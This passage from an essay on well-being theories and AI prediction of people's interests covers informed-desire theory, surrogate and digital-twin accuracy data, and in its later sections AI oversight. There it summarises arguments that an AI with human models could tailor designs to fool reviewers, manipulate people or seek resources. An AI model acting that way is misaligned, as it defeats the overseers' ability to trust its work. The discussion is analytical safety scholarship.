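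The goods on the list also need weights. T. M. Scanlon doubts that any theory will tell us how to compare such goods, because so much depends on context. A planner might know that the tenant would make one fewer hospital visit a year but see her friend weekly instead of daily, and still not know how to weigh the gain against the loss.

Critics find it élitist to tell people that something is good for them when they neither want nor enjoy it. One response is a *hybrid* theory, on which friendship and knowledge benefit people only if they enjoy or want them. The tenant's interests then depend again on what she enjoys or wants, so the problems of measuring pleasure and inferring desire return. Another response is to accept the charge of élitism but point out that a claim about what is good for the tenant implies nothing about how to treat her. An officer can think that the flat would be better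 for her and also that the council has no right to move her.

### Four answers about the flat

Suppose the invented forecast of how the tenant would feel in each home stays the same, and her neighbour will leave the street in the spring. The tenant doesn't know this, but if she did, she would want to move.

| What her good consists in | Advice | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure over pain | Move if she will probably live more than three and a half years | How each month would feel |
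| What she wants now | Stay | Her refusals, if they reflect what she wants |
| What she would want if informed | Tell her about the neighbour, then probably move | What she wants once she knows |
| Items on a list | Unclear | How much her health counts against her say in the matter and a few more months next door |

A council that asked only what she wants now would leave her in a damp house next to an empty one. On the other theories, a correct record of her preferences could still lead to the wrong advice.

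But the theories often agree when someone finds a better option. If drying out the house made her life there worth 4 points a month, the house would be better than the flat however long she lived. It would also give her what she wants now and protect her lungs, at least until spring. A planner that can think of such options may be able to serve her well without knowing which theory is true.

### The fully informed adviser

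Peter Railton developed the most influential version of the informed-desire view. Atheist Ethicist (2016), a philosophy blog, retells his example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill because he is dehydrated. Lonnie has to choose between milk and water. Water would make him feel better and milk worse, whatever he believes or wants.

Railton identifies a person's good with what they would want themselves to want if they looked at their present situation with full and vivid information about themselves and their circumstances, and reasoned without mistakes. We can think of this informed self as an adviser who has to say what the actual person should want, because the two have different needs. In an example from crazy88, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, and a co-author, someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her already knows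 and has no wish to look.

At first, this suggests that a machine could understand someone's interests. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, treats even moral inquiry as continuous with empirical inquiry. The adviser's recommendation to Lonnie depends on Lonnie's body and his desire to feel better, so a physical model with that one desire added could get the answer right.

David Enoch asks why anyone who bases a person's good on her desires should want to improve those desires at all. We charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to correct. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that information lets a desire be about the option as it really is. For example, someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it, yet love it if they tried it. This seems right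 to me as a defence of the basic idea, but it creates a problem by making tasting part of being informed.

### Tasting lives

Fifteen years earlier, Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, had argued that the approach is unworkable. His main argument, as crazy88 and the co-author report it, goes roughly like this:

1. To say which life is best for someone, the adviser must be able to evaluate all the lives open to them.
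2. Some lives can be evaluated only by experiencing them.
3. Experiencing one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias.
4. So an adviser who simply lives the lives one after another cannot evaluate them all fairly.

Ice cream tasters have a similar problem and solve it by rinsing their mouths between flavours. Sobel considers using amnesia in the same way between lives. The adviser lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. But she then has to judge each life from a perspective she didn't have while living it. She may have been content during a quiet year in the tenant's kitchen, but find it unbearably dull once she also remembers being an explorer. The process might drive her mad. If she stays sane, she might think ordinary life so limited that the real tenant would be better off dead, much as we might despair at the prospect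 of severe brain damage.

Sobel also objects that each person would have too many advisers. A person's outlook changes with age, so the informed tenant at age 79 may disagree with the informed tenant at age 81, and it seems arbitrary to let either decide.

Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion in 1995. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) contrasts choosing between licorice and peach ice cream with choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of determined insensitivity. Eating licorice doesn't change your tastes, but living either life would change what you can appreciate. For Rosati, an adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have no personality left on which to base a preference. Even if such an adviser existed, Rosati adds, the real person might not care what she wanted. An imaginary self who loves chocolate might recommend chocolate pie, but that gives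 someone who hates chocolate no reason to order it.

The weakest step is the premise that some lives can be evaluated only by living them. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate on LessWrong, reports that Anton Tupa rejects this premise. He thinks an adviser could judge a life flawlessly without taking up the point of view of the person living it, because he does not see how knowing what something is like is itself evaluative. If he is right, a mental-state model could in principle do the adviser's job. His view will not persuade anyone who thinks that a life is good partly because of how it feels and that descriptions can't convey this.

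Other replies lower the standard. Norlin thinks that Rosati shows the adviser is puzzling but not impossible, and that her arguments do not affect a theory in which the adviser knows only what the person herself is capable of knowing. A commenter on the LessWrong summary suggests that if equally well-informed advisers disagree, neither life may be better, though that answer, while honest, would not be very useful to the tenant.

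crazy88 and the co-author make the reply that matters most for AI. Railton wanted to define a person's good, so his account has to give the right answer in every case. A system that is only trying to find out what is good for someone can settle for being roughly right. They discuss this in connection with Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Instead of one adviser with amnesia, such an AI could simulate many versions of the person, developed from different starting points, and let them vote and trade like a parliament. For the tenant, the members might include a woman who stayed, a woman who moved and made friends, and a woman who moved and never unpacked.

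The parliament avoids the problems with amnesia because no member would need to keep several lives in mind, and voting lets it combine conflicting voices. But each member would still know only her own life from within, and might overrate or underrate parts of it. Somebody would also have to decide which versions got seats. And a simulation accurate enough to be useful might itself be someone the council had obligations to.

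None of this applies only to machines. The tenant's doctor and neighbour haven't lived her possible lives either. The tenant has lived one of them, unlike a machine without experience, but that life might bias her against the others.

### Choices that change the chooser

L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about the kind of ignorance the tenant has. She calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches you something you could not have learned without having it, as tasting a new fruit does. It is *personally transformative* if it changes what you care about most. Becoming a parent can do both. In her most famous example, becoming a vampire would do both too, so although all the vampires say they love it, they are judging by preferences that the change itself gave them.

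The usual advice for a hard choice is to imagine each outcome, decide how good it would be for you, and weigh it by its probability. Paul argues that you cannot do this for a transformative choice, because you do not know what the outcome would be like for you, and it may change your preferences. A move of one mile might be transformative for a woman who has always lived next door to the same neighbour, though it would not be for many people.

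Richard Pettigrew replied that she can treat her own future reaction as one more thing to be uncertain about. If there is a 70% chance that she will take to the flat, which would be worth 10 points more to her than staying, and a 30% chance that she will never settle, which would be worth 20 points less, the expected gain from moving is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

so she should narrowly choose the flat.

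This is reasonable if she can get the numbers. She can't get them by imagining the flat, but people who have made similar moves can tell her how it went, and a system that has collected thousands of such reports may estimate her odds better than she could alone. How well any outsider can judge the quality of someone else's life is a separate question. Paul worries that someone who decides only by such figures has stopped deciding from her own point of view. The figures can also leave out a disagreement between her present and future selves. The 10 points belong to a future tenant who has grown fond of the flat and seldom thinks of the old street. She might now see becoming that person as a loss, and reports from people who have moved can't establish whose view should count.

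### Serving the ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer asks what would happen if a system had options that the people it served could not understand. No human can give an example of an option that humans can't conceive of, so Conitzer writes the imagined memoirs of people who have somehow come to serve ants. On his definition, these people are aligned with the ants only if they do what the ants would want *by the ants' own concepts*. Looking after the ants well by human standards is not enough.

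In the first memoir, people build bridges for the ant colonies and spear anteaters with great satisfaction. When a disease strikes, they don't know what to do because they have studied only these tasks. In another, people have more freedom, and they farm anteaters and release them next to the colonies so that they can enjoy killing them. Restricting what people may do causes other failures. People who may only give the ants information can tell them where the food is but can't explain infection. People who may act only in ways that ants would recognise lead infected ants away from the colony, but it collapses anyway because the people aren't allowed to use an antifungal drug.

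In the last memoir, by a spaceship engineer, the Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has concluded that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light to see other colonies develop faster. The Council stopped talking to the ants about such things long ago and now relies on interpretation, about which there are several rival theories. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what ants would want here, since they would have to be very different creatures to understand the question. If the Council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting on its own view of what is good for them.

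The thought experiment is a serious problem for informed-desire theories. A fully informed ant would no longer be an ant, so it is hard to see why its advice should bind anyone who serves real ants. The problem is much less serious for the other theories. A hedonist can hold that the antifungal is good for the ants if it spares them suffering, assuming that ants can suffer, and most objective-list theories would count health as a good. Even a theory based on actual desires seems to recommend the drug, because if ants want anything, they want their colony to survive, and the drug achieves that whether or not they have a concept of fungus. Conitzer's servants fail in that case because their methods are restricted. His pessimism is much more convincing about near-light-speed travel, where the ants have no desire that could guide the Council. Wentworth's ghosts raise the reverse difficulty, of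 desires that correspond to nothing in the servant's model.

Conitzer also considers an AI that is far more intelligent than people but has no access to what it is like to be a person. He thinks its designers might be able to give it enough insight into human experience in advance, or that people could keep supplying that insight in some way. Just asking ants how they feel about their spaceship would not work, but the tenant can spend a week in the flat in January and say how she slept.

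## How well outsiders and AI systems predict what people want

If a patient in a coma has not said who should decide for her, most American states direct her doctors to a relative, called a *surrogate*, who has to choose what she would have chosen. Unlike the care planner, surrogates have feelings of their own and have often shared decades of life with the patient. If they still get her wishes wrong, sharing human experience with someone is not enough to know what she wants.

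### Relatives at the bedside

Researchers can't check a prediction against the wishes of somebody who is unconscious, so they use imaginary cases. One study asked patients to suppose that a stroke had left them in a coma for months, unable to breathe without a machine and unlikely to wake, and to say whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stopped. Each patient's surrogate then guessed the patient's answer. In 2006, David Shalowitz and two colleagues reviewed 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports that the surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

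Surrogates' 68% accuracy is modest, given that random guessing would get a yes-or-no question right half the time and some surrogates may have been married to the patient for forty years. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than those the law assigned, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy. In several studies, doctors were less accurate than the surrogates.

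Even 68% may flatter the surrogates, because agreement is easy when nearly everybody wants the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of 200 pairs, included a question about a drug that dissolves clots after a stroke:

| | Patient wants the drug | Patient refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicts yes | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate predicts no | 4 | 1 |

The surrogates were right in 192 cases, or 96%. But a stranger who predicted "yes" for everybody would have been right in 195. A statistic called *kappa* corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement we would expect if we paired surrogates with patients at random:

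κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

Across four questions, surrogates agreed with patients 76.5% of the time, but kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was at most 0.18. For a question about joining a clinical trial, it was −0.02, slightly worse than chance.

The 2006 review makes the effect of talking beforehand seem more settled than it is. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists two studies from the 1990s in which talking seemed to help. In one, with 50 pairs, earlier discussion was associated with a 29% rise in accuracy. In the other, with 60 pairs, surrogates did better if they had listened to the patient talk about her values. But *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites research in which planning ahead did not predict how accurately people knew their partner's wishes.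 In some studies, the only effect of talking was that surrogates were less likely to admit they didn't know.

According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, surrogates take confidence from earlier talks with their partner. That would be bad if the talks had not improved their knowledge. Surrogates also want to follow their partner's wishes but can't entirely set aside their own. Some of their errors may come from a different attitude to risk. A cautious husband may know exactly what his wife hopes for and still refuse a risk she would have taken.

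### Rating other people's lives

The best-known evidence on how well outsiders judge the quality of someone's life concerns disability. In 1999, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported on interviews with 153 people with various physical disabilities. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* recounts that 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent, although able-bodied people often assume that such lives go badly. Albrecht and Devlieger called this the *disability paradox*. The stroke researchers had found something similar in an earlier study, where over 70% of stroke survivors, most of whom still had some disability, rated their own health as good or excellent.

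*Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* accepts that disabled people sometimes use the scale differently, so that 7 out of 10 means "good for someone in my condition", but reports evidence that this can't be the main reason their ratings are higher than outsiders expect. Much of the error seems to come from healthy people's predictions. When they imagine a disability, they concentrate on what would be different, which psychologists call the *focusing illusion*, and they underestimate how far people adapt. A council officer imagining life in the damp house will probably think of the damp, and is less likely to think of breakfast, the radio and the neighbour at the door, which may take up far more of the tenant's day.

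Disability can still harm people. Nearly half of Albrecht and Devlieger's more seriously disabled group did not report a good life. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* cites studies in which becoming disabled lowered people's well-being, for some of them over the long term, and more steeply for those who became disabled when young or old. People who rate their lives highly may also benefit from a change in their circumstances. *Disability, discrimination and death* separates the question of whether life in a wheelchair is worth living from whether being able to walk would be better for the person. Likewise, the tenant may rate her life at 8 out of 10 and still be better off with dry walls.

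When outsiders disagree with people about how well those people's lives are going, it is not always clear who is wrong. *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome*, a review of 39 studies, found that these adults rated their quality of life higher than others rated it for them. The reviewers suggest that the adults may have had few other lives to compare with theirs, and that carers may have used their own lives as the standard. An outsider who mispredicts a person's rating has made a mistake, but one who predicts it correctly and disagrees with it may just hold a different theory of well-being.

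The ratings may not even be the totals of good and bad experience that a hedonist would want. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with ALS, which gradually paralyses them, disputes Albrecht and Devlieger's idea that people weigh the good in their lives against the bad. It argues that people with ALS treat their illness as a fact of life and report the good things they can still experience.

### Imagining and asking

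Trying harder to see things from the tenant's side might not help an officer avoid these mistakes. In 25 experiments published in 2018, Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley told some participants to adopt another person's perspective, then measured how accurately they read that person. The tasks included recognising emotions from faces and postures, telling fake smiles from real ones, detecting lies, and predicting which activities a spouse would enjoy. Perspective-taking did not consistently improve accuracy, although most people expected it to. If anything, it lowered accuracy overall, though it sometimes made participants more confident. They relied less on their own point of view, but what they used instead was no more accurate.

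In the last experiment, participants who could talk to the person whose answers they had to predict were more accurate. Eyal and her colleagues concluded that understanding somebody better requires getting new information rather than rearranging what one already knows.

These experiments weaken the claim that an adviser who can imagine the tenant's life has a large advantage over one who can only phone her. They don't refute the simulation theory, because participants without the instruction may have put themselves in the other person's place anyway, and several of the tasks had little to do with what anyone values. The experiments may also help explain the mixed results for surrogates. A patient who has told her daughter that she doesn't want to be "kept going by machines" has told her very little about whether she would want to join a trial of a stroke drug.

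### A rule that ties with the relatives

Shalowitz and colleagues wondered how well a predictor could do if it knew nothing about the patient at all. They used opinion surveys to write a simple rule. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if the treatment gives her at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and that otherwise she will refuse it. They then applied a rough version of the rule to the scenarios from the earlier studies that had enough detail. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. (The surrogates probably did better than 68% because these scenarios were easier.)

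Such a rule resembles LOOK-UP, the table that predicted falling objects without representing gravity. It does well because most people agree. In one national survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule cannot identify a patient who would want to be kept alive.

The researchers hoped to improve it by adding whatever characteristics turned out to matter, such as age or religion. Their example is a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. A computer would look up what similar people want and estimate how likely he is to want antibiotics. Later writers call such a system a *patient preference predictor*. It could advise the surrogate or replace her.

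Critics object that even an accurate predictor would fail to respect the man's autonomy, because it would rely on what other people want and on facts such as his doctorate, which he would not give as a reason for refusing antibiotics. His daughter may guess wrong, but she would base her guess on what she knows about him.

One reply is that giving a man the treatment he would have chosen is itself a way of respecting him, and that a loved one's guess may fail to do this. Shalowitz and colleagues also suggest that competent adults could state in advance whether they would rather rely on a surrogate or on the predictor, and that choosing the predictor would be an exercise of autonomy. E. J. Jardas, David Wasserman and David Wendler later reviewed the autonomy objections and argued that none of them justifies rejecting predictors.

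The second reply seems stronger to me, though it doesn't address patients who never stated a choice. Some evidence suggests that people would accept a predictor. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* cites earlier research in which patients strongly supported the idea, and 21 of the 26 experienced surrogates in its own study supported it too. However, they thought surrogates should decide how to use the predictions, and worried that hospitals might use them to deny expensive care.

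In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a *personalised* predictor to meet the autonomy objection. They would train a language model on material from the patient herself, such as her past treatment decisions, so that its predictions would reflect her own reasons and values. This is a good answer to the critics if the predictions depend on what is particular to her, but a model trained on everything she wrote could still make the same predictions for her as for any woman of her age.

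### Digital twins

Researchers have tested this with *digital twins*, language models that are given information about one person and asked to answer new questions as that person would. In one encouraging early study, a team built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. The twins predicted people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers when asked again.

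A second team created a public dataset called Twin-2K-500. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes how 2,058 Americans answered questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences in four rounds. The twins' accuracy on new questions was about 72%, or 88% of what people achieved when the researchers compared their answers with their own earlier ones. (That means people matched themselves only about 82% of the time.)

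But the second team had not checked how well a model would do if it knew only a person's age, sex, income and so on. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, did. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Each twin had its human counterpart's answers to over 500 earlier questions. The researchers scored each prediction as

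accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale

so if a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. They also measured the correlation between people's answers and the twins' answers to each question:

| Source of the predictions | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
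| Model told 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full digital twin | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds because random answers score 0.629. Adding the 500 answers to the 14 demographic facts improved accuracy so little that the difference could easily be chance.

Details beyond demographics helped more with the correlation, which reflects whether the twins put people in the right order. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only demographics might predict 3 for both. Full twins might predict 3 and 5, which are just as far off on average but in the right order. A council could use that order to work out which tenants would mind a move most. Still, a correlation of 0.197 is weak, and means the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation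 between people.

More capable models did not solve the problem. The main results came from GPT-4.1, but the researchers also tested other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on the dataset. The highest correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. Newer models may do better, but this suggests that the twins' weak results were not due to a lack of model capability.

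The twins' answers varied less from one another than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer differed by 0.252 of the scale from the answer of the person it modeled, but by only 0.175 from the answer the same model gave with no personal information. The twins' answers also tended to be better informed and more rational than people's. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

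One of the studies looked at *default effects*, people's tendency to go along with whichever option is preselected. The twins showed a strong default effect in a famous published experiment but none in a newly designed one. They had probably learned the famous result from their training text. A twin that tends to give sensible, well-informed answers might well accept the dry flat on the tenant's behalf.

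*Post-training*, the tuning that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant, may be partly responsible. *Synthetic Personalities* cites a 2026 benchmark, Psych-201, on which post-training made models from several families match human behaviour less closely. Telling a chat model to play a particular person did not improve its predictions about individuals. Training a model to give good advice may therefore make it worse at predicting whether people will follow that advice.

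In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four older models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person would. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and adding more posts did not reliably help. The models did best on people near the middle of each trait, for whom a guess at the average is nearly right anyway. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a person's actual trait scores instead of the posts, it turned them into fairly consistent answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism, so its difficulty lay in inferring the traits from the posts.

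### Whose description of a group?

If twins fall back on demographics, it matters whether language models describe demographic groups correctly. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared answers to the same open questions from members of a group speaking for themselves, outsiders imitating a member, and language models told to be one. The study involved 3,200 people, 16 identities and four models from 2023.

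For some groups, the models' answers resembled those of outsiders more than those of group members. On questions about what it is like to belong to the group, this happened in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models) for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. The effect did not appear on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

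Wang and colleagues trace this to the training text. People writing online rarely state who they are, and when a text does mention that somebody is blind, a sighted person may well have written it. When one model was asked about immigration while playing a person with impaired vision, its answer began with the caveat that it might not be able to see the details of the Mexican border. This closely resembles the focusing illusion. A sighted person who imagines being blind thinks first about not seeing, even though a blind person asked about immigration would probably talk about immigration.

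Wang and colleagues also argue that training *flattens* groups. It rewards a model for producing the most likely text, so the model tends to give a group's most typical answer and lose the differences within the group. Using a name that suggests an identity, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of a label like "Black man" often brought the answers closer to what members of the group said, but did not close the gap. They limit their claims to models trained in the usual way on online text, and the models they tested are now old. The problem is still serious for the tenant, because much of the text about frail women of 79 comes from their children, their doctors and the council.

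### Thirteen of twenty

People can also judge for themselves whether a system understands them. Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, argue that researchers should study how encounters with AI feel to people, and describe an experiment of this kind, which Yun, Su and Wang (2026) detail in *AI and My Values*. Twenty people, mostly in their early twenties, chatted for about a month with a companion called Day, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Day's instructions were to be a curious friend and did not mention values. AI systems then used the chats to draw a map of what mattered to each person, answer questions in their voice, and fill in a 57-item values questionnaire on their behalf.

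By the end, 13 of the 20 agreed that AI can understand human values, though some may have thought so beforehand. Only 7 agreed that AI can have human values. So at least six people accepted the first claim but not the second, which is close to the distinction between representing a perspective and having one. Yun, Taranova and colleagues compare such a system to a thermometer, which measures temperature without feeling warm.

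The systems' results were mixed. On average, their questionnaire answers matched a participant's exactly 30% of the time and came within one point, on a six-point scale, 64% of the time. In a blind comparison, 15 participants thought the profile from their own questionnaire represented them better, while 5 preferred the AI's. As in the stroke study, some of the agreement was easy to reach by chance. For the value that people place on thinking for themselves, the AI came within a point 75% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.01.

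Some of the AI's errors were odd. It decided that one participant did not care about being wealthy, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. It decided that another did not care about his country's security, because the subject had never come up, although he had rated security 5 out of 6. After reading the AI's explanation, he began to think that it was right and that he didn't think about the subject.

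A persuasive explanation can therefore make a prediction look more accurate than it was, by changing the views of the person it was about. Yun, Su and Wang stress that they measured participants' perception of the AI's alignment, not its actual alignment. The 13 votes are good evidence that people can feel understood, but weak evidence that the AI understood them. An elderly tenant who was less sure of herself might be even easier to persuade.

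An adviser also has to notice when a value is at stake even if nobody mentions it. Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila tested this in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024), using early versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. All three gave good answers to direct questions about dignity, such as whether a policeman violated an Indian man's dignity by ordering him off the pavement. In four scenarios that only implied a threat to dignity or well-being, ChatGPT missed the threat in all four, Copilot caught it in one, and Gemini had mixed results on two and missed it in the others. These results come from only seven prompts to early versions, so they are weak evidence about current chatbots.

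Khamassi and colleagues give a more useful account of what noticing requires. They think a system must understand what the values are, reason about people's intentions, and represent the effects of actions. A physical model is built to represent the effects of actions, but it has no variables for values or intentions.

### What the scores are evidence of

If understanding is an ability, predictions like these are the right kind of evidence for it, especially in new cases. The standard they set is lower than one might expect, since a care planner that matched the tenant's closest relative might still be wrong about her a third of the time. On some other accounts, matching a relative is not enough to show understanding, because a one-line rule did so without representing any patient. The relatives may also have understood much that the questions didn't cover, such as what would comfort the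 patient while she was dying.

Surrogates and carers share our form of life and still make large mistakes, so experience does not guarantee accurate prediction. Language models' scores, good or bad, can't settle whether a predictor needs experience at all, because the models learn from people's accounts of themselves, and the twins also had their counterparts' own answers. Even the rule about comas came from surveys about which conditions people consider worse than death. A physical model could apply that rule if given it, but the researchers did not get it from physical facts. None of these studies tested a system that had to predict people's wishes without any of their testimony.

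Nearly all the scores also measure how well someone's preferences were predicted, but not everyone who decides for another person is trying to follow that person's preferences. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports that the five surrogates who did not support a predictor would not have used one because they had decided according to what they thought was best for the patient, rather than trying to work out what the patient would choose.

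## Serving people without modelling them

Surrogates who decide by what is best for a patient have to form some view of her interests. A smoke alarm doesn't model anything, yet it can save a tenant's life because its designers already knew that fires are bad for her. Perhaps the council's system could serve the tenant in the same way, by forecasting damp and falls and leaving people to decide what to do about them. The system would not need to model what she wanted.

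Some AI safety researchers go further and argue that a system may be safer if it knows nothing about people.

### The transit system

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made this case in their 2019 piece *Thoughts on Human Models*, which is about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. By a "human model" they mean any model of what people value or approve of, or of how they think and behave. Their main worry is that a model of what people approve of when they have limited time and information may not capture what they want on reflection, because the two can differ.

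Suppose we have built a powerful AI and want it to design the mass transit system for a new city. We are not sure it is safe, so we first run it in isolation on data from an imaginary city, and then on data from stranger imaginary ones. Its designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and statistics. Should we now give it the real city's data?

Kumar and Garrabrant think the answer depends partly on whether the system models people. If it doesn't, it can't aim for our approval, so a design that looks good to us probably is good. If it does, the design may look good only because the system tailored it to us.

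Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose 60 of every 100 designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones. If the system has no model of the reviewers, they approve only 20% of the bad designs. They therefore approve 54 good designs and 8 bad ones, and the chance that an approved design is good is

54 / (54 + 8) ≈ 87%

Now suppose the system knows what reviewers look for, so that 90% of its bad designs get past them too. They approve 54 good designs and 36 bad ones, and the chance falls to

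54 / (54 + 36) = 60%

That was the chance before anybody looked at the design, so the review has told us nothing.

However, a model of people could also improve the designs. If knowing what passengers want made 90 designs in 100 good, an approved design would be good 90% of the time, even though approval would still be no evidence that the design was good. The argument is therefore about how far we can trust a review, and doesn't settle which system would design the better railway. But reviewers who can't trust their own review may be unable to tell whether they have the system that is right 90% of the time or the one that is right 60%.

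Kumar and Garrabrant say we need an independent audit. They compare the problem to an exam, where a score is a worse guide to what a student knows if she studied past papers instead of the subject. They concede that leaving people out of the model doesn't remove the problem entirely, because engineers who keep adjusting a system until reviewers accept its designs may select for designs that fool reviewers. But they think this pressure is weaker, because it acts only when somebody revises the system. The care planner could have the same fault if it learned which recommendations council officers sign.

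Giving an AI a model of people could carry other risks. A good psychological model would help the system predict which mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook, making manipulation easier. Programming errors could also do more damage, because a system that accidentally pursued the reverse of its goal would be much worse if the goal concerned human preferences than if it concerned solving puzzles. Outsiders might threaten the things people value to extort concessions from a system that cared about those things. And a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

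### What is hard to leave out

Kumar and Garrabrant do not claim that these arguments are decisive, and they admit that avoiding human models is hard. One difficulty is that even if an AI were superb at proving theorems or assembling materials atom by atom, it isn't obvious how to use it to improve anyone's life. Somebody would have to turn "look after the tenants" into tasks that a system could carry out without knowing anything about tenants. Written objectives also tend to leave out things we care about, so a planner whose only aim is to keep the walls dry might run the heating all night in July.

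Another difficulty is that ordinary tasks contain information about people. A transit system is for passengers, so it is hard even to specify the task without modelling them. The care planner's moisture readings would change whenever the tenant cooked, bathed or opened a window, so they would also reveal her daily routine. Kumar and Garrabrant think that even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever set them. They suggest that an AI would be less likely to develop human models if it learned in computer-generated worlds rather than from human-made text and video. But a system that had never encountered anything human would be a strange choice for planning someone's care.

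They also think that modelling people should be done very well if it is a good idea, and not at all if it is a bad one. This seems right to me, and it counts against the likely compromise of giving a planner a crude model of people. With such a model, the planner might be able to get its recommendations accepted but not to tell whether they were good for anyone.

A system can serve interests it does not understand if somebody who understands them has already turned them into tasks. That works for smoke alarms because fire is bad for nearly everyone in the same way. It is much harder when the tenant's interests depend on her particular life and nobody at the council knows enough about it to write the tasks.

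### Can people oversee a system that knows nothing about them?

By 2021, when Garrabrant discussed the subject with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, he had what he considered a stronger argument. If a system's job is physics, its overseers only need to check that it isn't thinking about people at all. If its job requires thinking about people, they have to distinguish legitimate uses of its model of people from manipulation, which Garrabrant thought might be hopeless. Shah was more optimistic about oversight, but he agreed that this was harder to check.

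However, a system can learn about people from oversight itself. Shah first argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, not on who gives it feedback. Garrabrant replied that many safety methods have people judge how a system reasons as well as what it concludes, and that these judgements contain a lot of information about the people making them. Shah came to think this was plausible. He guessed that such feedback might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, though he admitted making up the number. He thought it would make almost no difference to a sales system, which has to model people anyway.

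Overseers could avoid this by judging only results or using an automatic score. But the system would have to discover for itself how to reason, and might reason in a way nobody could follow. Garrabrant thought these two risks were so different in kind that researchers should work on both. Shah thought the approach with human feedback was more than a hundred times as likely to work. He also doubted that a much more intelligent system would stay ignorant of people. If it had goals, it might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the world and the people in it. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on such systems forever, because human values have to be taken into account at some point.

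Oversight without human models is most promising when somebody can check the results without consulting anyone's opinion. The council can check a forecast of damp with a moisture meter, but it has no instrument for checking whether the tenant was right to stay.

### A harm that nobody listed

Most proposals for safe AI include the human perspective somewhere, and where they include it affects which harms they can miss. Suppose a council plans to move a tenant to a new flat. Her current neighbour knocks on her door every morning, so if she fell, somebody would find her within a day. In the new flat, she might lie on the floor for a week. Neither woman thinks of the knock as a safety measure, and nobody has mentioned it to the council.

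In *guaranteed safe AI*, people write down in advance what they consider acceptable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes systems with three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification defines mathematically which effects of the AI's actions are acceptable. The verifier uses the world model to prove that the AI meets the specification, or to put an upper limit on the probability that it fails.

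The guarantee depends on the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, then an AI with a proof covering n steps will meet the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With a risk of one in a thousand each day, the guarantee for a year is 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is poisonous depends on what human cells are like, which nobody can deduce from the laws of physics alone. Likewise, the planner can't deduce from those laws that somebody knocks on the door every morning, though it could observe this with a sensor.

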